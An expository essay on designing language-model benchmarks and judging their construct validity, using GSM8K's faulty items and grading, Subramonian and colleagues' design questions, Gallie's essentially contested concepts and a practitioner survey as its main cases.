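# Questions to ask when designing a benchmark of a model capability

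## What a benchmark is and what its designer should ask

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. It has a task format, a set of test items and a scoring rule. Benchmarks also guide investment and engineering effort, as Truong, Tu and colleagues observe in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025).

A benchmark score measures how well a model did on particular items. Readers usually want to know about a capability, meaning what the model can do beyond those items. Much of benchmark design concerns whether the score supports a claim about the capability.

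### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a convenient example because it is simple and many people have scrutinized it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI to find out where language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) go wrong on problems that take several steps, and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 problems, with 1,000 for testing and the rest for training. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

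*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints one of the training problems, in which Natalia sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The task is to find how many she sold altogether. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

The task is what the model has to do: here, answering word problems like this one. The task format is the form the work takes. In this case, the model receives the problem as text and writes out a solution that ends in a number. The same task can have different formats. For example, a benchmark for summarising text may require the model to copy out the most important passages or may let it write new sentences.

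The items are the problems and an answer key, the set of outputs that the benchmark treats as correct. In GSM8K, the key holds one number per problem. The scoring rule is exact match, which means that a program awards a point if the final number in the model's response is identical to the number in the key. A response that reasons soundly but gets the final number wrong earns no point. The score is the percentage of test problems that earn the point.

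A designer should ask what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For GSM8K, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the answer as "multi-step mathematical reasoning" in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. This is a construct, an abstract property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from observable behaviour. Intelligence and socioeconomic status are also constructs.

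### From a score to a capability

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025. This score means only that the last number in the response matched the answer key on about 95 of every 100 problems. Concluding that a model can do multi-step mathematical reasoning requires several further premises, each of which could be false.

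The items and the answer key have to be sound. Cobbe and colleagues had a contractor other than the writer re-solve every problem, fixed or discarded those that produced disagreement, and estimated that under 2% of the remaining problems were faulty. Vendrow and colleagues later put the figure at about 5%. One faulty item gives a farmer ten stalls of cows in the first sentence and twenty in the second. If 5% of the items are faulty and a model scores 95%, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the missing points are due to the model's mistakes or the benchmark's. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the items, they found that the faulty ones had been hiding some real mistakes that the leading models of January 2025 still made on elementary problems.

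A designer should also ask whether models can take a shortcut, which is a way of scoring well without the capability that the benchmark is meant to test. The most obvious shortcut is having seen the answers. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems can end up in models' training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this directly by giving the same models both GSM8K and GSM1k, a newly written set of comparable problems. Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops. The leading models showed little or no drop. Memorisation had therefore inflated some scores, but it cannot account for most of the models' performance.

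Reporting a single percentage also assumes that the total contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, so that it doesn't matter which items the model got right. Truong and colleagues worked out that if this is true, and if a model's answers to different items are independent once its ability is fixed, then all the items draw on one underlying ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. (Psychometricians call this the Rasch model.) Models that get one item right should then also tend to get any other item right. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern, so a person should review it. Truong and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks in this way and had reviewers check the fifty most suspicious from each. In the worst benchmark, 84% of those fifty had real flaws.

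GSM8K may not measure a single ability. Cobbe and colleagues attribute its difficulty both to interpreting the problem and to reasoning through the steps. One score may be enough if models that are better at one skill are also better at the other, but otherwise two models with the same score could have quite different weaknesses.

### Conceptualisation and operationalisation

Faults in a benchmark come from either its conceptualisation or its operationalisation, and the two kinds of fault need different repairs. A conceptualisation is an account of what a task or construct involves and what counts as doing it correctly. An operationalisation turns that account into items, an answer key and a scoring rule.

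GSM8K has a clear fault of operationalisation, because a widely used grading program rejects some correct answers over their formatting. In one problem, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, for a total of seven dollars. Truong and colleagues found that the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the problem gives its prices with two decimal places. It also failed to match "15.0" with "15". Of the first 100 problems they reviewed under this grader, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of such grading failures. Invalid questions can greatly affect the results. In one comparison on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, rose from third from the bottom to second place after reviewers revised them.

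The fault in conceptualisation is harder to see. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the correct number by flawed reasoning, and they print an example. Exact match gives such a solution full credit, though it is unclear whether it counts as multi-step mathematical reasoning. They called these cases false positives, so they evidently cared about the steps, but they did not require sound steps for a problem to count as solved.

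A perfect grading program would fix the problem with $7.00, but someone would still have to decide whether a right answer reached through flawed reasoning should count. That is a decision about what the construct is.

Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) make the distinction between conceptual and technical disputes central to their account of benchmarks in *It Takes Two to Tango*. They concede that it often blurs, since two people who seem to share a conception of a task may turn out not to. The distinction is still worth making, because a designer who mistakes a conceptual dispute for a technical one will keep improving the grader without resolving the critics' objections.

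### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. When the interpretation is about a construct, such as a capability, this is called construct validity. Validity depends on the interpretation, so the same GSM8K score may be good evidence that a model can solve school word problems but poor evidence that it can reason logically about any subject.

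Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, drew the kinds of validity together from political science, education and psychology. These are the ones that matter most for benchmarks:

| Kind | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible to an informed person | A model that cannot add two small numbers should not come near the top of GSM8K |
| Content | The benchmark captures the construct fully. One part of this is substantive validity: the benchmark draws on everything relevant to the construct and on nothing else | Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status, because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
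| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated | Models that do well on GSM8K should do well on another sound set of school word problems |
| Discriminant | Scores do not vary with things that lie outside the construct | A model should not do better on a problem merely because its numbers are common in the training data |
| Predictive | Scores predict an outcome outside the benchmark | Taller people generally weigh more, so a measurement of height should help to predict weight |
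| Consequential | The effects of using the scores are acceptable | Developers drop a benchmark once models reach about 95%, and then have little reason to remove the remaining errors |

Two of these examples are real. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that results on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in the training data, and Vendrow and colleagues criticize the habit of retiring benchmarks early, as in the last row. Jacobs and Wallach also list hypothesis validity, which is whether the scores support what researchers already believe about the construct. They admit that it overlaps with predictive validity, and some traditions merge the two.

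Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree, so none of this can be treated as a checklist. Some of the evidence for validity can also mislead. Agreement between tests, for example, is weak evidence if the tests share a flaw. Scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending may agree with one another because they all count arrests instead of crimes.

Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of the benchmark they introduced. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from findings like this one that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since a benchmark without published evidence may still be good, though its users have no way of knowing whether it is.

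### The questions

Subramonian and colleagues, drawing on a survey of practitioners and a reading of the literature, proposed a set of questions for anyone who builds a benchmark. They want designers to answer them before, during and after construction and to publish the answers. They had not tried the scheme out when they proposed it. In plain words, the questions are these:

1. Which capabilities does the task involve, and why those? How do they differ from the capabilities that other benchmarks for the task are meant to test?
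2. How might people dispute which outputs are correct, which methods are acceptable and which are unacceptable? Who took part in deciding? What would it mean to "solve" the task?
3. Does the designer define the contested constructs that are bound up with the task? Does the name of the task or the benchmark claim too much?
4. Might the benchmark limit progress to one conception of the task? Is there room for other people to propose a different one?
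5. Which kinds of validity may the benchmark lack, and why? If a model did exceptionally well, what could anyone conclude?

A construct or task is "contested," as the word is used here, when competent people understand it differently, so a designer cannot assume any single definition.

GSM8K came out before these questions did, and its designers addressed some of them better than others. Cobbe and colleagues described the capabilities in some detail. They named reading and reasoning as the main difficulties and explained how their problems differed from earlier sets, which were smaller, more repetitive or, in the case of MATH, too hard to show progress at the time. They treated arithmetic as a nuisance and gave their models a calculator, because the models often planned a solution correctly and then miscalculated. But the calculator was part of their experiment, not the benchmark, so other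 researchers could leave it out. Bean and colleagues would have had the designers build it into the benchmark, so that scores from different laboratories would be comparable.

Cobbe and colleagues relied on agreement among contractors to check that answers were correct. This catches slips, but not a reading that the contractors share and other people do not. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists an item whose answer depends on the phrase "twice the cost". Of 134 models, 107 took it to mean doubling, including every leading reasoning model, but the answer key uses a different meaning. Other items omit necessary information. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of the multilingual version of GSM8K, found a problem that asks for a length of time without saying that the answer should be in minutes.

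Disagreement about the correct answers can change what an experiment appears to show. In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, in which they added a supposedly irrelevant clause to problems in the style of GSM8K. The accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and they concluded that models match patterns and do not reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, using 945 newly generated problems because Apple had not released its own. Accuracy at first fell by about as much as before. The experimenters then had another model check whether each added clause really was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. Many of the others included information that a sensible person might take into account, such as a remark that some goods had been on sale at a different price "last month".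 On the 117 problems that passed, accuracy fell by between zero and two percentage points, so for these models the apparent failure of reasoning was mostly a disagreement about what the problems meant. Two checking models disagreed about many borderline cases, but the fall disappeared with either model's selection.

Cobbe and colleagues did not define what it would take to solve the task, and later researchers have used different definitions. Researchers have commonly called a benchmark "saturated" at somewhere between 90% and 95%, blamed the remaining errors on bad items, and moved on. Vendrow and colleagues want 100% on a cleaned set. The looser standard may be enough for someone tracking how far models have advanced, but it is not enough for someone who wants to trust a model with the accounts.

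GSM8K has a suitably modest name, which stands for the grade-school math it contains. Grander names are common, and Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to presenting a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress in AI. But the construct behind GSM8K, mathematical reasoning, is disputed. Wallach and colleagues note that education researchers define it in several competing ways, and that benchmark designers start from different definitions. For MATH, the definition concerns problem-solving, and for FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, it concerns what AI might contribute to mathematical research. In their review, Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a contested definition.

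Scoring GSM8K by the final number favours people who think of mathematical reasoning as getting the right answer. The score is no use to someone who thinks of it as giving a sound justification. That person can still use the dataset, though, because Cobbe and colleagues collected full written solutions as well as answers, and other researchers have since built tests that grade the steps.

Designers should also ask what anyone could conclude from an exceptional score. Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K and judged it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They were more critical of extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". That judgment is about right. Once someone has cleaned the items and fixed the grader, a high score is good evidence that a model can solve grade-school math problems, but it is very little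 evidence of logical reasoning in general, and no improvement to the grader would change that.

### Three views of what a benchmark is for

How much weight a designer should give each of these questions depends on what they think a benchmark is. Subramonian and colleagues hold that practitioners often disagree about the task itself, so a designer should above all state how they conceive of the task and leave room for other conceptions. Wallach and colleagues regard a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like those of the social sciences, and think the designer should define the construct explicitly and then gather evidence that the scores are valid. One could also hold that a benchmark need only rank models in the right order, in which case the designer can leave the construct vague as long as better models reliably score higher.

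## The view that practitioners disagree about the task itself

Subramonian and colleagues argue that people often reject a benchmark because they understand the task differently from its designer, not because it was built badly. One of their examples comes from MNLI, a benchmark for natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence is "Isn't a woman's body her most personal property?" and the second is "Isn't a woman's body sacred property?" Three of the five annotators answered that the second follows from the first and two that it does neither, and the designers used the majority answer.

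More careful annotators might well have split the same way, because both sentences are questions and it is unclear whether one question can follow from another. MNLI's designers think a question entails the set of its possible answers, but they left this view out of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Until someone decides what inference between questions means, it makes little sense to call any label for this item a mistake.

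### The case for the view

If two people disagree about what a task includes, a benchmark with full content validity under one person's definition will omit something or include something extra under the other's. They will judge the benchmark differently even if every label is accurate and the grading program works perfectly.

A complaint about a benchmark may come from a disagreement about the task or from a defect in the benchmark. According to Subramonian and colleagues, earlier work on how to build benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP) had generally assumed that everyone understood the tasks in the same way, which would make every complaint a report of a defect. Yet critics who object that a benchmark does not test "real-world" language may mean different things by "real-world". If so, the designer should explain which kinds of text the benchmark covers and why. If everyone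 agrees about which kinds of text matter but the designer couldn't get hold of them, the benchmark needs more text of those kinds.

Practitioners' understanding of a task also changes over time, sometimes under the influence of a popular benchmark such as SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A benchmark can therefore lose support even when no one has found a new fault in it.

### Three sources of conceptual disagreement

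People may disagree about which capabilities a task involves. Subramonian and colleagues use "capability" broadly, to include handling many genres of text as well as reasoning. They say that some practitioners identify capabilities by starting from an application and asking what its users need. Others start from an ability that interests linguists, or that seems essential to any general language system, and devise a task that requires it. People who take these different approaches can easily give the same name to tasks that require different abilities.

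They may also disagree about which outputs and methods are correct. Someone translating from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it must choose a gender that the original doesn't supply, and the right choice can be unclear. Some researchers expect a model that answers questions about a passage to use word order and work out what the pronouns refer to. Many object when a model gets its answers from accidental regularities in the test items. Someone who cares only about right answers need not share either concern.

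Finally, the task may depend on an essentially contested construct. Subramonian and colleagues use this term for constructs, such as language understanding and justice, whose significance people generally grasp but often disagree about what they look like in practice. Sentiment is another example. A typical sentiment benchmark relies on the assumptions that sentiment runs from positive to negative, that a reader can identify it from text alone, and that most readers would identify the same sentiment.

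These sources of disagreement depend on one another, as they do in coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. A story might say that the school burned down and that the school then moved into a church hall. A building burned and an institution moved, so whether the two mentions refer to the same thing depends on what one means by identity, which is a contested construct. The meaning chosen determines the correct answer, which in turn determines the capabilities involved, since only a strict notion of identity requires a model to distinguish buildings from institutions. OntoNotes, a common benchmark for the task, does not capture near-identity, so its scores don't measure how well a model handles it.

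Methods and capabilities also overlap. Someone who says that reading comprehension requires working out what pronouns refer to is naming both an acceptable method and a capability.

### Disagreement about operationalisation

People who agree about the task can still disagree about the format, the items or the scoring rule. Many researchers agree, for example, that an automatic score for a translation should match the judgments of human readers. BLEU, a long-established scoring rule, counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, but its scores match those judgments poorly. Critics have proposed replacements without having to change their view of what translation is.

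Subramonian and colleagues sort complaints about benchmarks by the kind of validity they concern. Wrong labels damage face validity. A question-answering benchmark that contains only multiple-choice questions lacks substantive validity, because people ask questions in many other ways. BLEU's poor match with human judgment is a failure of convergent validity.

The two kinds of disagreement are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. Subramonian and colleagues illustrate conceptual disagreement with the creation of MNLI, whose designers thought that natural language inference should cover many genres of text and criticised an older benchmark, SNLI, for drawing on only one. But an appendix to the same paper lists "handle various domains" among the capabilities that SNLI's designers also meant to test. If both teams wanted a test that works across domains, MNLI's designers were objecting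 that SNLI failed to provide one, which is a disagreement about operationalisation. The two teams may still have had different conceptions, but their papers do not contain enough detail to tell. Subramonian and colleagues cite such difficulties as a reason for designers to write down their conceptions.

### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The phrase "essentially contested" comes from philosophy. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) compares two disputes about a picture. If one person thinks the artist used oils and another thinks tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may have different ideas of what art is, and examining the picture will not settle that. Gallie argued that disputes over art, democracy, social justice and religion can go on for ever and still be rational.

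He explained this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, relying on speed, direction, swerve or spin. There are no points and no official judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and every team's supporters believe that theirs does and try to convert the others. The supporters are arguing about what counts as good bowling as well as which team is best at it.

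Gallie set out seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It is appraisive, meaning that to apply it is to credit someone or something with an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently. Democracy may be mainly the power to vote governments out, or equal access to office, or continuous participation by citizens.
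4. The achievement is open. Changing circumstances may alter what counts as achieving it, and nobody can say in advance how.
5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All parties derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept. For democracy, this is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.
7. It is plausible that competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

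The last two conditions answer the objection that the supporters may be using one word for several things, such as fast bowling and straight bowling, and would stop arguing if they noticed. Gallie accepted that many disputes are like this, but he thought the teams were playing the same game because they shared an exemplar.

Subramonian and colleagues mention the fifth and sixth conditions but do not check their own examples against them. The check is worth doing because a designer can clear up a vague term by defining it, but if the term is essentially contested, a new definition only adds another position to the dispute.

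### Whether "language understanding" and "sentiment" qualify

"Language understanding" meets Gallie's conditions fairly well. People who say that a model understands language are usually crediting it with an achievement. That achievement has many parts, such as knowing what words mean, drawing inferences and connecting words to things in the world, and people weigh these differently. Some doubt that anyone could understand language from text alone. Expectations have also changed as models have improved. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the designers of GLUE, a set of tests for general language understanding, proposed SuperGLUE when they came to believe that many models had already surpassed non-expert humans on GLUE. Competent human speakers can serve as the exemplar, though a vague one, which Gallie allowed.

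Some researchers plainly recognise the dispute. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages to argue against the idea that language models merely string words together without regard to meaning, but it also questions the construct validity of some well-known benchmarks on which models score highly. Benchmark designers are often less aware of the dispute. Subramonian and colleagues complain that practitioners write about language understanding without explaining what they mean or acknowledging that others disagree. The complaint seems fair, but it fits badly with the label "essentially contested concept". Gallie holds that people who use such a concept knowingly use it against other people's uses, and a designer who assumes that everyone agrees is not doing that.

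The seventh condition is the hardest to judge. Critics who deny that models understand language have prompted better tests, but nobody has shown that the dispute does more good than agreement would. Gallie thought this would usually be very difficult to decide. The first condition does not always hold, because a psychologist might use "understanding" to name a process, without implying praise. Experiments could then, in principle, establish which systems have it. So "language understanding" is essentially contested in the public argument about whether models understand, but it may not be in a laboratory that has given it a technical meaning.

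"Sentiment" fails Gallie's first condition, because calling a film review negative does not credit the review with any achievement. Researchers also don't seem to be defending rival accounts of sentiment. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (2023) examined 38 reviews of the field and found that only seven defined sentiment explicitly. Another 20 implied a meaning by describing what they analysed, and the remaining 11 gave no definition or an uninformative or circular one. Several reviews appeared to equate sentiment with opinion, emotion or attitude. This looks like the confusion that Gallie wanted to exclude, in which people use one word for several things and only need to distinguish them.

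Sentiment is still contested in the ordinary sense, but the designer can easily address this by specifying what the benchmark tests, such as the writer's opinion of a product. People who want to study moods can then see that they need another benchmark. The same remedy works for some of the other constructs that Subramonian and colleagues call essentially contested. For example, papers that call for performance "on par with humans" often don't specify whether they mean crowdworkers or trained linguists, and doing so would remove most of the difficulty.

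A one-sentence definition won't work for "language understanding", because critics will reply that it omits what matters. Gallie advised people in such disputes to treat rival uses of a term as a permanent source of criticism of their own. He thought that evidence could still change people's minds, even without a general rule for deciding who is right. In his example of a sport, a fine performance by one team may win over a wavering supporter of another, and make that team's other supporters notice that their team faces a challenge it must answer. An experiment in which a model fails once researchers have removed a shortcut can have the same effect on people who thought that the model understood language.

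Subramonian and colleagues add advice that Gallie did not give. They urge designers to give priority to the perspectives of marginalised people, because they argue that valuing all sides equally would perpetuate existing relations of power. This advice about whose conception should prevail doesn't follow from the observation that conceptions differ, and a designer could accept the taxonomy without it.

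### The survey

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 46 people with experience of NLP, 32 of them academic researchers, about eight language tasks. They recruited participants through Twitter, Slack groups, mailing lists and a technology company. Participants who knew a task read a one-sentence definition of it and rated it on a scale from 1 to 6.

For clarity, a 6 meant that the NLP community states and understands the task's objective clearly and consistently, and a 1 meant that people in the community understand it differently. Participants also rated how well common formats capture the skill behind the task, how good the usual datasets are, and how well the usual metrics (scoring rules) capture performance. The average ratings were as follows:

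| Task | What the model does | Raters | Clarity | Formats | Datasets | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Decides whether one sentence follows from another | 30 | 3.93 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Sentiment analysis | Identifies opinions and feelings in a text | 46 | 4.28 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Summarisation | Shortens a text but keeps the key information | 32 | 4.50 | 4.16 | 3.81 | 3.53 |
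| Question answering | Answers questions from a given source | 39 | 4.85 | 4.18 | 4.13 | 3.87 |
| Dependency parsing | Finds which words in a sentence modify which | 18 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.56 |
| Coreference resolution | Finds expressions that refer to the same thing | 18 | 5.17 | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| Named-entity recognition | Finds names of people, places and organisations | 34 | 5.18 | 4.76 | 4.35 | 4.71 |
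| Machine translation | Translates from one language to another | 34 | 5.26 | 4.59 | 4.35 | 3.76 |

Subramonian and colleagues conclude that practitioners do not conceive of tasks clearly and consistently. They point out that no task received the top score of 6 from everyone, and that scores for the clarity of natural language inference and sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6. The lack of a unanimous 6 proves little, since hardly anything gets full marks from every respondent. Even natural language inference scored above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Participants seem to have found most of the tasks reasonably clear and to have had real doubts about one or two.

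Unfamiliarity with the task does not explain those doubts. The six participants who called themselves experts on natural language inference rated its clarity at 3.83 on average, slightly below the 3.96 from people with only a passing knowledge of it.

The range from 2 to 6 is more interesting, but it reflects how participants saw the community, not how differently they themselves conceive of the task. A participant who gave sentiment analysis a 2 and another who gave it a 6 might define sentiment identically and disagree only about what their colleagues think. Subramonian and colleagues used these perceptions as a proxy because they judged it infeasible to collect people's own conceptions and compare them numerically. The definitions at the head of each set of questions may also have made the tasks seem more clearly defined than they are. Because few participants gave ratings below 4, most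 of the differences between tasks are compressed into the upper part of the scale.

Another problem is that the sample overrepresents English speakers and probably people in the United States. Subramonian and colleagues reply that agreement was weak even within this narrow group, but the survey did not measure agreement directly.

### Clarity and the quality of benchmarks

Less clear tasks have benchmarks with lower ratings, as we would expect if conceptual disagreement makes people distrust benchmarks. Subramonian and colleagues call the association weak, especially for metrics, but the averages in the table suggest a stronger one. Across the eight tasks, the linear correlation between clarity and rating is 0.91 for formats, 0.84 for datasets and 0.62 for metrics. These figures are only rough, because eight tasks are very few and averages hide the variation between individuals.

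Much of the weakness in the correlation for metrics comes from machine translation, which has the highest rating for clarity but the third-lowest for metrics. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.82. This fits the idea that people can agree about a task and still think its benchmarks use poor metrics. However, the seven experts on machine translation rated its metrics higher than the 27 people with passing knowledge did, at 4.29 on average against 3.63. Subramonian and colleagues offer summarisation as another clear task with poor metrics, but its clarity rating is the third-lowest of the eight, so its poor rating for metrics is roughly what one would expect.

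It is doubtful how far these results support the taxonomy. Subramonian and colleagues take the association as a sign of conceptual disagreement and its weakness as a sign of disagreement about operationalisation. On that reading, almost any correlation between zero and one would have supported both claims. They also acknowledge that participants' opinions of a task's clarity may have influenced their opinions of its benchmarks. The same people gave both ratings within a few minutes, so someone who liked a task could have rated everything about it generously.

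A more direct test would give practitioners difficult items and ask what answer they would accept and why. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that future work study disagreement between annotators. Such a study would need some care, because annotators disagree for other reasons too. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on natural language inference, lists ambiguous sentences and unclear guidelines as causes, along with differences in how annotators understand the task.

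### What benchmark papers claim to test

The second body of evidence is a review of benchmark papers. For each of the eight tasks, Subramonian and colleagues read the papers that introduced the two to four benchmarks participants mentioned most often, and noted which capabilities the designers claimed to test. The capabilities claimed for benchmarks of the same task overlapped only partly.

Their leading example concerns two news summarisation benchmarks, both meant to test language understanding. XSum's designers claim to test whether models can generate novel language, handle linguistic phenomena such as paraphrase, and handle various domains. CNN/Daily Mail's designers claim to test whether models have knowledge from outside the benchmark.

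The CNN/Daily Mail and XSum papers appear to describe much the same feature, which the reviewers filed under different headings. The reviewers based the entry about outside knowledge on a single phrase in the CNN/Daily Mail paper, which says that a summary may use words that do not appear in the source document. They based XSum's entry for novel language partly on the observation that its reference summaries contain sequences of words absent from the articles.

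Coreference resolution is a better example. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of sentences with puzzling pronouns, which its designers meant to require thinking and background knowledge. OntoNotes is a collection of annotated news, broadcasts and weblogs that its designers hoped would be broadly applicable. The two teams probably didn't have the same thing in mind. Even here, one could reply that they were working on different tasks, since many researchers count the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of commonsense reasoning.

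If a paper doesn't mention a capability, that is also weak evidence that its designers thought it irrelevant. Subramonian and colleagues note that authors may leave things out for lack of space or to please reviewers. Some of the datasets, such as the Penn Treebank (a collection of parsed sentences), did not start out as benchmarks. The review shows that designers describe their aims inconsistently and often too briefly for readers to tell whether they disagree.

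### Later evidence and the untested questions

On a larger scale, Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Most designers of recent language model benchmarks therefore do not take the meaning for granted. Harmlessness, a common target of AI alignment benchmarks, is among the contested examples and seems a good candidate for Gallie's list. However, the reviewers' judgments were only moderately reliable. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

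The evidence that the questions themselves help is weaker still. Subramonian and colleagues were confident in the questions because they drew them from a systematic study of practitioners, papers and benchmarks. That is a reason to think the questions are relevant, but a designer could answer all of them candidly and still build a poor benchmark. Papers by other researchers cite the work, including *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), but nobody seems to have compared benchmarks built with and without the questions.

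The nearest thing to a trial used a different set of questions. Liu and colleagues, including Blodgett, who helped design the original set, drew up a worksheet of 20 questions based on methods from educational testing. It is more demanding than the original set because designers must support their choices with evidence as well as describe and justify them. The researchers used it to examine the existing benchmarks BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found poorly conceptualised capabilities and many design choices that nobody had justified or documented properly. A worksheet can therefore expose gaps in finished benchmarks, but the study doesn't show that designers who fill one in beforehand build better ones.

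Practitioners can check whether a benchmark fits their intended use without waiting for its designers to document it. *BenchBrowser* (2026) introduces a tool that takes a practitioner's description of an intended use and retrieves relevant items from many benchmarks, so that the practitioner can read them and see whether they match. In human evaluations, the tool found relevant items. Someone who already knows what they mean by a task may learn more from an hour of reading the items than from the designer's statement of intent, particularly if the designer says only that the benchmark tests language understanding.

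## The view that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and must be validated

A designer can explain exactly what they mean by mathematical reasoning and still build a test that measures something else. People who regard a benchmark as a measuring instrument therefore want both a definition of the capability and evidence that scores rise and fall with it. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers should learn from social scientists how to gather this evidence. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology, democracy and media bias.

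### The case for the view

Knowing a model's capabilities helps people predict what it will do in untested situations. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made the equivalent point about people in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A psychologist can show, without mentioning anxiety, that a test predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. But a counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has measured how it correlates with test scores, and must rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general.

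A school that wants a model to tutor its pupils in maths is in the same position as the counsellor, because the pupils will ask questions that aren't in any benchmark. A GSM8K score doesn't help the school if it reflects only skill at GSM8K.

Researchers can be wrong for a long time about what a test measures, because a misleading score looks just like a valid one. Cronbach and Meehl describe a series of studies that measured empathy by asking a judge to observe someone briefly and predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis later showed that the scores depended on several traits that affect how the judge perceives anybody, so they were no evidence that the judge could understand a particular person.

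StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, had a similar problem. According to Wallach and colleagues, the designers defined stereotypes only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build the benchmarks had to rely on their own ideas, which may have conflicted. For example, they may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. Liu and colleagues cite a CrowS-Pairs item which states that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both statements are true, so a model's preference for this text is weak evidence that it produces harmful stereotypes.

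Cronbach and Meehl's argument suggests that a rough idea of reasoning is enough to start measuring it, even if nobody can define it well yet. Their best example is temperature. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a column of mercury doesn't resemble heat, but it roughly agreed with what people felt, which gave them their first reason to trust it. Different observers also got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on the scale. Physicists eventually explained why mercury expands, and the thermometer replaced touch.

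Intelligence tests have a similar history. Psychologists first valued Binet's test because its results agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test and tried to find out what had misled the teachers. This example is less reassuring than the thermometer, since psychologists had no equivalent of the physics that explains why mercury expands. But it does show that a measure can improve on the judgments researchers first used to check it, as anyone who wants to measure reasoning in AI models must hope.

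### From an idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels, illustrated here with mathematical reasoning:

| Level | What it is | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people mean by the term | Solving school problems, proving theorems, spotting patterns, explaining why a method works, contributing to research |
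| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to things that an observer could see | Solving arithmetic word problems by steps that each follow from the problem or from earlier steps |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures and materials that produce the numbers | The answer key, guidelines for people who check the steps, a program that adds up the results |
| Measurements | The numbers themselves | A model solves 88% of the problems |

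A systematised concept is a conceptualisation that requires the designer to name the observable features that matter, which Wallach and colleagues call indicators, and to say how they combine into a measurement. Indicators for mathematical reasoning might include whether the final answer is right, whether each step is valid, and whether any steps are redundant. Existing benchmarks differ in which of these they use, and their designers seldom present the choice as part of a definition of mathematical reasoning.

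The rule for combining indicators can change which model scores higher. For example, model A might get 95 of 100 final answers right but reach 10 of them through an invalid step, while model B gets 90 right and reaches only 2 of them that way. A wins 95 to 90 if only answers count, but B wins 88 to 85 if the steps must also be valid.

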